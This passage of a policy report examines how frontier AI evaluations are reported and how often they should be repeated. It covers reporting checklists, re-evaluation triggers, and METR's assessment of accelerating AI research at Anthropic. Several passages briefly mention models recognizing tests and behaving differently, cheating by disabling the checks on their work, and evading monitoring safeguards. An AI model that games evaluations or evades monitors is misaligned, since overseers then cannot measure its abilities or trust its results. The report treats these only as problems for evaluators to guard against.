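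The right margin of error also depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The 12-point margin applies to the broader claim, about the larger population. The margin for accuracy on the 60 test questions alone is smaller, and running each question several times reduces it further. Regulators usually care about the broader claim, since attackers won't limit themselves to the questions on a test.

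### The conditions behind a score

In the earlier example, M-1 solved 40% of the hacking tasks without internet access, while a rival solved 55% with internet access and five attempts at each. Suppose M-1 had only one attempt at each. With five attempts, its score could be as low as 40%, if it always solves the same tasks and never solves the others. If it instead has a 40% chance on every task, its score would be 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The rival's 55% falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the published scores which model is better at hacking.

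With more fields filled in, the two records might look like this:

| Field | M-1 | Rival | How it affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | M-1, tested in March | An alias, tested in April | The rival's score may not apply to the model now on sale |
| Tools | No internet | Internet | The rival could look up techniques, or even answers |
| Attempts | One per task | Five per task | Extra attempts can only raise the score |
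| Elicitation | Default prompt | Two weeks of improving prompts | M-1's score may understate its ability |
| Safeguards | Filters on | Filters off | Refusals may count as failures for M-1 |
| Human baseline | None | Professionals solved 50% in a day | Only the rival's readers can tell how hard the tasks are |

Every difference except the missing baseline and the uncertain snapshot favours the rival. A reader might reasonably suspect that M-1 is at least as good, but would need a new test to find out.

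Real comparisons fail in similar ways. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for its o1 and o3 models on a virology test. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer. When the test's designers required every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which differences in testing software gave the same Llama model scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge benchmark.

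Testing every model under identical conditions is not always fairest, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice from government bodies in nine countries and the EU. It recommends that testers always grade answers in the same way, but accepts different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. These differences between models are another reason to require publishers to record their test set-up without prescribing it.

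### STREAM and Audit Cards

STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** the danger that the test concerns, the scores that would count as evidence for or against it, and an example question
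- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how the testers checked the grading
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the active safeguards and the techniques used to bring out its ability
- **Performance:** typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** human scores, or a reason for using another comparison
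- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreements

A publisher gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for a more complete answer. The criterion on interpreting scores is especially useful. For full credit, a publisher must give the score ranges that would count as evidence and state whether it set them before or after the test. In one example answer, a publisher commits in advance to treating a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than helping with real experiments. Without that commitment, the publisher could choose a reassuring threshold after seeing the score.

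STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, allows publishers to leave out details that would help an attacker. To get credit for those details, the publisher must give them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a clear account of a poor test can earn full marks. The paper warns against using STREAM directly to decide whether a model is safe.

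Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently graded most of the tests, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini tests. All three authors then discussed the grades, settled a few disagreements by majority vote, and invited the companies to object.

There are 23 criteria if alternatives such as human and automated grading count as one. The Gemini report at least partially met no more than five of the 19 applicable criteria on any test, and the Claude report no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI's reporting varied within a single document, from 11 of 20 criteria on one test to eight of 22 on another. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each at least partially met by at least one company, so every company could improve by copying its rivals.

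No company met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full description of its elicitation, or specific conditions that would have changed its conclusion. The missing detail on elicitation is probably the most serious gap, because without it a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to test it. Google also compared Gemini only with its own earlier models, which hid how Gemini compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on three more, although the human score on one test came from a harder version.

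All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. Reports have also changed since then, as Anthropic's 300-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows. The study is better evidence that a checklist can reveal gaps than of their current size.

STREAM contains little on the testers' independence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a report on an evaluation should cover who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The testers should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each of these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined, 0.35 for their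 access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information on that last point.

Those omissions matter more as lawmakers come to rely on outside evaluators. A company that looks for a lenient evaluator could still publish a technically complete report, and readers would have no reason to suspect it had done so. Grades also varied within companies. The average grades of four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a company's general reputation for openness is a poor guide to any one report.

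### Work at NIST and ISO

Standards bodies are working on broader formats but have made few fields compulsory so far. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft of voluntary practices for running and reporting automated tests, which NIST published in January 2026. In July, NIST released Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), which provides draft templates for documenting datasets and models.

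The model template has one required field, which must identify the model well enough for a reader to tell whether a given model is the one described. That would help supply the missing link between reports and snapshots. But the evaluation field is optional, so a document with no test results could conform. The template also covers only a model's design and weights, so it would exclude M's 98% filter and its new web-browsing tool.

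The draft does let anyone make the template stricter for a particular use by writing a "profile" that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory. A profile for frontier models could require evaluation results and use STREAM's criteria as the detailed fields.

NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit the final version to the American committee that works with the International Organization for Standardization. That committee would have to propose it to the international committee on AI standards, which would have to accept it before the usual negotiations could begin. Any resulting standard would be voluntary, and companies probably won't have an agreed version for some time.

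### What machine-readable fields add

A reader can compare two reports by hand, but not thousands. Batzner and colleagues created a common file format that records who ran a test, which model and settings they used, how they accessed the model, what the score means and, optionally, every individual answer. The format marks whether a higher score is better, so that software doesn't treat a high toxicity score as a success. It shows unknown settings as missing instead of filling in a guess. By May 2026, their public database held more than 200,000 results.

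*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined such records with information about models and benchmarks and examined about 102,000 results. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none.

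Some of these gaps may overstate the problem, because automatic collection can miss a setting that a developer reported in a long PDF. Anyone using the database would still have to look for it there.

The database also shows that scores are rarely checked, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark have results from only one party. Of 181 groups of results in which several organizations used the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than 5%. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the differences may be due to chance, particularly on small tests. Software can still find the large ones and list the settings that differ, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

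A legal requirement for machine-readable reports, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would achieve little without a list of compulsory fields. A file containing only a model's name, a benchmark and a score would be easy for software to read but no easier to interpret than a line in a press release.

### What a complete record can hide

A publisher could fill in every field truthfully and still mislead readers. It might accurately describe its elicitation as "default prompt, no fine-tuning", but readers wouldn't know how much better a determined team could get the model to perform.

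Good elicitation also uses up test questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, that testers use 70% to 80% of the questions to improve their prompts and keep 20% to 30% for the final score. On a 60-question test, that leaves 12 to 18 questions for the final score. A score of 30% would have a margin of error of 21 to 26 points, roughly twice the margin with all 60 questions. Publishers need much larger tests if they want both strong elicitation and a precise result.

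Selective reporting is hard to detect. Suppose a publisher runs eight sets of 60 hacking tasks, and its model's true success rate is 30% on each. The lowest of the eight scores will average about 22% by chance alone. If the publisher reports only that score, every field in the record will still be correct. The publisher could prevent suspicion of selective reporting by registering its plan before testing and sending a log of every run to an outside body. But none of the 635 benchmarks in the database that Reuel and colleagues examined had a link to a preregistered plan.

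A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Testers can record any mention of being tested in the model's written reasoning, but a model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed. Cheating can raise a score, for example when a model finds the answers online or disables the checks on its work. Reading the full transcripts helps catch cheating, so testers should keep them, but publishing transcripts of successful attacks would be reckless.

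One organization could instead test every model itself on questions that no developer has seen. NIST has started a programme of this kind, initially for models that handle images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The developer then no longer chooses which results to publish. Weak elicitation would still be a problem, and a model might still recognize that it was taking a test.

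### Public and confidential items

Some useful details should go only to regulators or independent verifiers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines which details those are for models that companies use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research and generating training data. Some of these models aren't for sale, so outsiders can't test them and may have only the company's report to rely on.

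Charnock and colleagues leave the exact boundary to developers for now, but their reasoning supports roughly this division:

| Item | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure | Public report | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with public models | Early warning of a jump in dangerous skills | Reveals unreleased products | Broad description of differences | Detailed results and the model's lineage before release |
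| Share of computing used by internal models | Shows how fast AI is taking over research | Reveals strategy and may make rivals race | Rounded or relative figure | Exact amounts |
| Tasks and independence | Shows how far a mistake could spread | Reveals working methods | General kinds of task | Specific systems, and how long models work unsupervised |
| Human review of changes to training systems | Shows whether anyone would catch sabotage or errors | May attract criticism | Share reviewed and general method | Details of the review process |
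| Safeguards and attempts to defeat them | Lets experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them | Types of safeguard and whether anyone tested them | Monitoring methods and known weaknesses |
| Behaviour that the company watches for, and its planned response | Shows whether it has prepared for trouble | May reveal poor preparation | Main warning signs and responses | Incident details and internal procedures |

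They recommend starting with four items that offer a large benefit with little burden: differences in ability, safeguards, human review of training changes, and the behaviour a company watches for. They also recommend that companies report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

Their distinction between security and reputation is important. Publishing a weakness in a monitoring system could help someone exploit it, which is a good reason to keep it confidential. Embarrassment is a much weaker reason, since the public has an interest in knowing if nobody reviews most changes to a company's training systems. However, a company that must publish every unflattering discovery may stop looking for problems. Letting verifiers investigate privately and then publish their overall judgement would reduce that temptation.

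Confidential reports still depend on the company's honesty unless someone can check them. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic presumably didn't know about them, so it could not have reported them on a form.

The same division would work for released models. For almost any test, publishers could safely disclose the snapshot, tools, number of attempts, state of the safeguards and margin of error. They could give verifiers the dangerous questions, the most effective prompts and the transcripts, and publish the verifiers' conclusions.

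### An experiment with readers

The studies of real reports measured how complete they were, not whether better reports lead to better judgements. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, including engineers and policy specialists, who generally liked their system, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. They left more systematic usability tests for later. McCaslin and colleagues had five people grade two reports with a late draft of STREAM, then clarified the wording. This tested whether readers could apply the checklist consistently, but not whether they could judge a model's capabilities.

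Medical researchers have studied a similar problem. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) compared how different readers applied a medical reporting checklist to research on rheumatic disease. It measured their agreement, corrected for chance, rather than their accuracy, because judging a report's quality is partly subjective and has no definitive right answer.

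An experiment with AI reports could also measure accuracy, because researchers can find out what a model can do. They could test a dozen open-weight models far more thoroughly than publishers normally would, including with fine-tuning and powerful tools. They would then use a more ordinary set of results to write two reports on each model, one in free form and one in the standard format. Some reports would contain deliberate faults, such as weak elicitation, missing runs or a score from an earlier snapshot of the model.

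Officials, professional evaluators and journalists would each receive one version of the reports at random, then judge whether the model could give a novice serious help with hacking and which of two models was more capable. If readers of the standard reports agreed with each other more often and were right more often, lawmakers would have a strong reason to require the format. If they agreed more but were no more accurate, the format would mainly be making them confident in the same mistakes, and the money would be better spent on access for verifiers.

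The deliberate faults would show which problems a format can expose. A careful reader could catch the wrong snapshot by comparing two fields, but would probably not notice the missing runs unless someone outside the company had logged them.

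## How soon does an evaluation go out of date?

An evaluation can go out of date on the day a publisher updates its product, or stay useful for a year if little changes, so no single interval suits every model. Six months is a common interval in laws, bills and company policies. It is defensible when progress is slow and a model is well short of a dangerous level, but it may be too long at the pace of progress that outside evaluators recently estimated at Anthropic.

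### Three causes of ageing

An evaluation can go out of date when the publisher changes the system. In the invented example of Model M, the company tested M-1 in March, fine-tuned it into M-2 in May and added web browsing in June. The company knew the date of each change in advance, so a rule could have required a new test before customers got each update.

Users may also find ways to get more out of a model that hasn't changed. A hacker might write a program that splits an attack into small steps and has M-1 check its work after each one. The weights would be the same as in March, but the 40% score would no longer show what a hacker could do with them. The publisher might discover this in its usage logs, but if the weights are public, it might never find out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that OpenAI's policy accordingly treats any one-time attempt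 to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The world around the model changes as well. A hospital might put equipment online that M-1 could already attack, or a laboratory supplier might stop checking its customers. The risk can also fall, for example when software companies fix the flaws that M-1 can exploit.

A log of product changes would record only what the publisher did. A calendar-based schedule can prompt a check for all three causes, but the check may come months late.

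### Gains after release

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and others, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of how much a model can improve after its original training. It reviews published results for techniques such as tools, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers, and estimates how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to using more than five times the computing power, and some to more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

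Those estimates are rough. They came from benchmark results, not new experiments, and each technique helped with some tasks more than others. The gains from two techniques also may not multiply when the techniques are combined.

More recent results show large effects but not how quickly they build up. Batzner and colleagues cite two scores for one Llama model that differ by about 15 points because of the testing software alone. If the lower score had come from March and the higher from September, a reader might have mistaken the gap for six months of progress. Extra computing time, such as five attempts at each hacking task instead of one, could raise M-1's score even more.

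Anthropic's May 2025 policy counted six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation as a reason to reassess a model. The company used calendar time because it had no metric for estimating the effect more precisely. Testers could develop one by keeping a few open-weight snapshots fixed and giving a new team the latest tools every three months. Each team would have the same budget and fresh questions of similar difficulty. A steady rise in scores would give a rate of improvement for unchanged models, which is needed to set a re-evaluation interval.

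### Four kinds of trigger

A rule can require a new test after a set time, a set growth in effective compute, a jump in a model's measured ability, or a publisher's change to a component. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. A new method that reaches the same ability with half the computing power doubles a training run's effective compute.

| Trigger | Example from a company policy | What it can miss | How a publisher could game it |
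|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Microsoft screens models at least every six months | A major change the day after a test | Test just before an update, or repeat an easy test |
| Growth in effective compute | Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fourfold increase | New tools and changes in the world | Use a low estimate, or restart the count after each small update |
| Jump in capability | Magic, a coding start-up, set a trigger at 50% on a coding benchmark | Abilities that the benchmark doesn't test | Train for the benchmark, or put little effort into elicitation |
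| Component change | OpenAI lists new features and the release of weights | Better use of an unchanged model | Divide a large change into minor ones, or bury it in a long log |

A publisher can easily avoid re-evaluation without breaking any rule by comparing each new version only with the one before. Four updates that each increase effective compute 1.5-fold together amount to about a fivefold increase, but none of them alone would reach a fourfold trigger. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this problem by comparing a model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment.

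A capability trigger poses a different problem, because the publisher has to test the model to find out whether it needs re-evaluation. Cheap automated tests can do this, but small ones are imprecise. If a model solves about 40% of tasks, comparing scores from two separate sets takes about 185 tasks in each to bring the 95% margin of error on the difference down to 10 percentage points. Reusing the same tasks would make the comparison more precise, but the publisher could then train its model on them.

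Abraham and Bucknall propose combining three triggers, with a different duty for each:

- **Capability:** The publisher must do a full re-evaluation if a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses, or introduces a new dangerous ability.
- **Drift:** The publisher must update its documentation if the service's answers to a large set of prompts shift past a calibrated threshold.
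- **Component:** The publisher must log any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, tools, routing or computing power per answer, within a fixed time.

For Model M, the browsing tool added in June would require a log entry. If browsing also raised the hacking score past the threshold, the company would have to fully re-evaluate the model. This division of effort is sensible because a company that had to repeat every test after every change to a filter might put off urgent fixes.

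Abraham and Bucknall give their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count. They also accept that a publisher could optimize its model for the reference tests while its behaviour drifted in areas the tests don't cover. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

The proposal has a larger gap, because all three triggers depend on a change in the service. If users found a much better way to hack with M-1, none of them would apply. The proposal therefore needs a time limit too, so that publishers eventually retest models they haven't changed. Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models for future work.

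### What companies have promised

The first company policies set numerical triggers for testing. Anthropic's September 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's December 2023 draft set its trigger at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first policy, published in May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

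Companies had dropped many of these numbers by December 2025, when METR compared the policies of 12 companies. All but three, those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, covered the timing or frequency of tests. Anthropic had kept its fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval to six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had one of the strictest schedules, aiming to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

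OpenAI had moved to a list of events that would trigger its framework. It would apply the framework to every frontier model it planned to release, to agents that substantially advanced the frontier, and to minor updates that brought unexpectedly large gains. It would also apply it after a significant change in how it offered a model, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features. The FRONTIER Act gives almost the same three examples of a substantial modification.

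Google DeepMind promised another risk assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The promise ended once the company retired the model or released a more capable one, even though customers might still be using the old one. Other companies can also keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A re-evaluation duty should last as long as the publisher allows anyone to sell access to the model.

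Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version introduced Risk Reports, which assess the company's overall level of risk, and committed Anthropic to publishing one every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By 8 July the company had revised the policy four more times. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

Revisions can correct mistakes but also make successive reports harder to compare. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists several policy changes since the previous report, including a new threshold for AI-driven research and new rules on the dates a report covers.

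Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine publishers documented substantial re-evaluation for major releases, but only two explicitly flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Companies therefore tend to test most visibly when they launch a new product.

### A rule for the interval

A publisher has to find a problem and deal with it before its safety margin runs out. The margin is how much a model's ability could grow before the existing safeguards became inadequate. So

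interval + time to test and act < time until the margin runs out

Suppose ability doubles every d months, the margin is a factor of m, and testing and acting take t months. Then

longest interval = d × log₂(m) − t

If the margin is fourfold and the doubling time is four months, the margin lasts two doublings, or eight months. Testing and acting on the results takes two months, so the longest interval between evaluations is six months. If the doubling time falls to two months, the margin lasts four months and the longest interval is two months. These numbers are illustrative.

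In this example, halving the doubling time cuts the interval by two-thirds, because the publisher still needs two months to test and act. If ability doubled every month, the margin would run out just as the publisher finished responding, so no interval would be short enough. The publisher would instead need stronger safeguards, a quicker response or slower releases.

The rule needs a scale on which ability can keep doubling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A percentage doesn't work because M-1's score of 40% can't double twice. The rule also assumes steady growth, but a powerful new tool could use up half the margin in a day, so publishers would still need to test before making such changes.

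The publisher of an open-weight model can't withdraw released copies or add a filter to them, so the time it needs to act is unlimited and no re-evaluation interval can satisfy the rule. The margin on the day of release has to be wide enough to cover whatever users later achieve with the model.

### The pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast AI ability is growing at a leading company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying staffing figures, employee surveys, the computing power used in training and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October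 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

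The table below applies the interval rule to show how much this uncertainty matters. It keeps the illustrative fourfold margin and two months to test and act, and uses a four-month doubling time as the old pace.

| Pace compared with before | Doubling time | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 1.1 times | 3.6 months | 5.3 months |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 months | 3.7 months |
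| 1.9 times | 2.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 2.9 times | 1.4 months | 0.8 months |

A six-month interval would be only slightly too long if the lowest estimate is right, but the publisher would have to test about every three weeks if the highest is.

METR's findings are stronger evidence against fixing any interval in law than for choosing a particular shorter one. They concern successive new models, including some Anthropic has not released, so they don't show how fast users are getting more out of an old snapshot. Many of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much of the work of making a biological weapon. A slow period before late 2025 may also make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the full case.

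The pace might also keep rising. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, though only as a subjective estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers must have become. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Growth in training compute has not accelerated, so better methods must account for the doubled pace. Methods are only one source of progress, which means they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
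2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the effective speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's model is deliberately simple. But if better models keep speeding up research, the doubling time will shrink between tests, and a publisher that based its re-evaluation interval on last quarter's pace would wait too long to test again.

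Published estimates of the speed-up have changed quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an Anthropic system card six weeks earlier had put it at 1.5 or more, and that another had put it at about 1.7. Part of the rise to 1.9 came from adding newer internal models to the data, so it doesn't prove that the pace increased in those weeks. Still, applying the illustrative rule to the 1.5 figure would have given an interval of 3.3 months, a month longer than the newer estimate gives.

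### The August risk report

The August report can be used to test how well a schedule works in practice. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that plausibly results from automated research. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved without significant help from AI. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

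In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

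The distinction mattered because the threshold was exactly two. With a plausible range as wide as METR's, no one could tell whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03. A better rule would require the company to publish the range and start preparing once a substantial part of it lies above the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found that those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. The episode is therefore an example of a late warning rather than a disaster that better timing would have prevented.

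The company updated its position before the next scheduled report. In early November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card covers a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the company's future research.

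Acting on expectations was sensible, because a company that waits for past results to confirm an acceleration will always respond late. But the announcement came 118 days after the date of the models in the August report. Under a strict six-month schedule, the public might have waited until February 2027.

METR published its outside review 113 days, or about 3.7 months, after 15 July. If a publisher waited for a review like this before acting, the illustrative fourfold margin would allow an interval of 4.3 months at the old pace and about nine days at twice that pace. Publishers should therefore be ready to act on their own preliminary results while the reviewers finish.

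Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up. New abilities will reach the public more slowly during the pause, but users can still find better ways to use existing models. The pause may also make the EU code's six-month update more important, because Claude Fable 5.2 could remain the company's best public model for longer.

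A company that pauses public releases may still use better models internally. For those models, the interval should start when the company gives most of its staff access. METR used that date to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

### Frequent tests or thorough ones

Testing more often helps little if the tests become too shallow to find anything. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, but METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and it did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage. Repeating the survey three months later would have added little.

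Thorough evaluations take time, and METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would fill most of a 13-week quarter. By contrast, METR's October review of another part of the August report was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the company's own account (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from their tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If so, testing will take longer while faster progress leaves less time for it.

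The interval rule can compare the two approaches. Suppose a thorough test takes two months, including the time to act, and measures ability accurately. A quick test takes half a month but might understate ability by a factor of two. A publisher that relies on the quick test can then count on only half of its apparent fourfold margin. On these invented numbers, the longest intervals would be:

| Doubling time | With the thorough test | With the quick test |
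|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 month | None is short enough | 0.5 months |

The thorough test allows a longer interval between evaluations than the quick one unless ability doubles in less than a month and a half. Under these assumptions, even progress at twice the old pace would not justify replacing thorough tests with quick ones.

Publishers can combine quick tests with thorough ones. Microsoft's policy is to screen models quickly at least every six months and assess more deeply any that show frontier capabilities. The EU code similarly lets signatories run lighter evaluations at set points and look more closely if the results are worrying. A publisher could run the quick tests automatically every month and a thorough test after an alarm or once the maximum interval has passed.

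If a publisher runs 20 independent tests every month and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm in about 64% of months. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Repeating a failed test on new questions would remove most false alarms with little extra work, and the publisher could reserve more demanding work for tests that fail again.

A legal duty could allow at most six months between thorough tests and require each report to set an earlier date for the next one when the interval rule calls for it. The publisher would have to state its estimated margin, the pace it assumed and how long it needs to test and act. It could still claim a slow pace or a wide margin to put off the next test, so it should have to use the faster end of any plausible range. If M's publisher claimed a fourfold margin, an independent verifier could ask to see the test that supported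 it and ask whether the testers had used the tools that customers have now.

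## Do legal duties change what publishers do, and at what cost?

Disclosure laws have changed behaviour in some industries, but it is too early to tell how much the AI laws have changed what publishers do. California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for four. Compliance seems to cost the largest publishers little money. People who can check a report properly and are free to publish what they find are much scarcer than money.

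### The voluntary record

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies since 2023 on 100 items, such as where they got their training data and how they enforce their usage rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025.

Neither change reflects openness alone, because the researchers' methods also changed. In 2023 they gathered public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, in which the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each. Much of the rise therefore came from asking companies for information. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the items, raised the standard for several of them and scored a different set of companies.

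Four of the 13 companies in 2025 were new to the index, and all scored low: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point fall in the average score. The rest is some mixture of stricter scoring, the departure of companies scored in 2024, and real declines in disclosure.

Some of the decline in disclosure is well documented. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though its 2025 transparency score was still among the three highest in the index. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped taking part.

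Commercial pressure seems to explain much of the difference in how much companies disclose. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and the top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask hard questions before they sign a contract. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and survive, although IBM has fewer frontier secrets to protect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

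Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than non-signatories. This is weak evidence about the code's effect, because the Commission had published it only that July and companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

The index doesn't measure whether reports are published on time, and some voluntary ones haven't been. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, as TechCrunch reported. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 now requires the report by the day of deployment, so a company in Google's position would have to defend the delay. OpenAI's argument would depend on whether the model met the law's definition rather than the company's own.

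### The first year under law

An early dispute over SB 53 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. Fortune reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with that rating, to stop it from acting deceptively or against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

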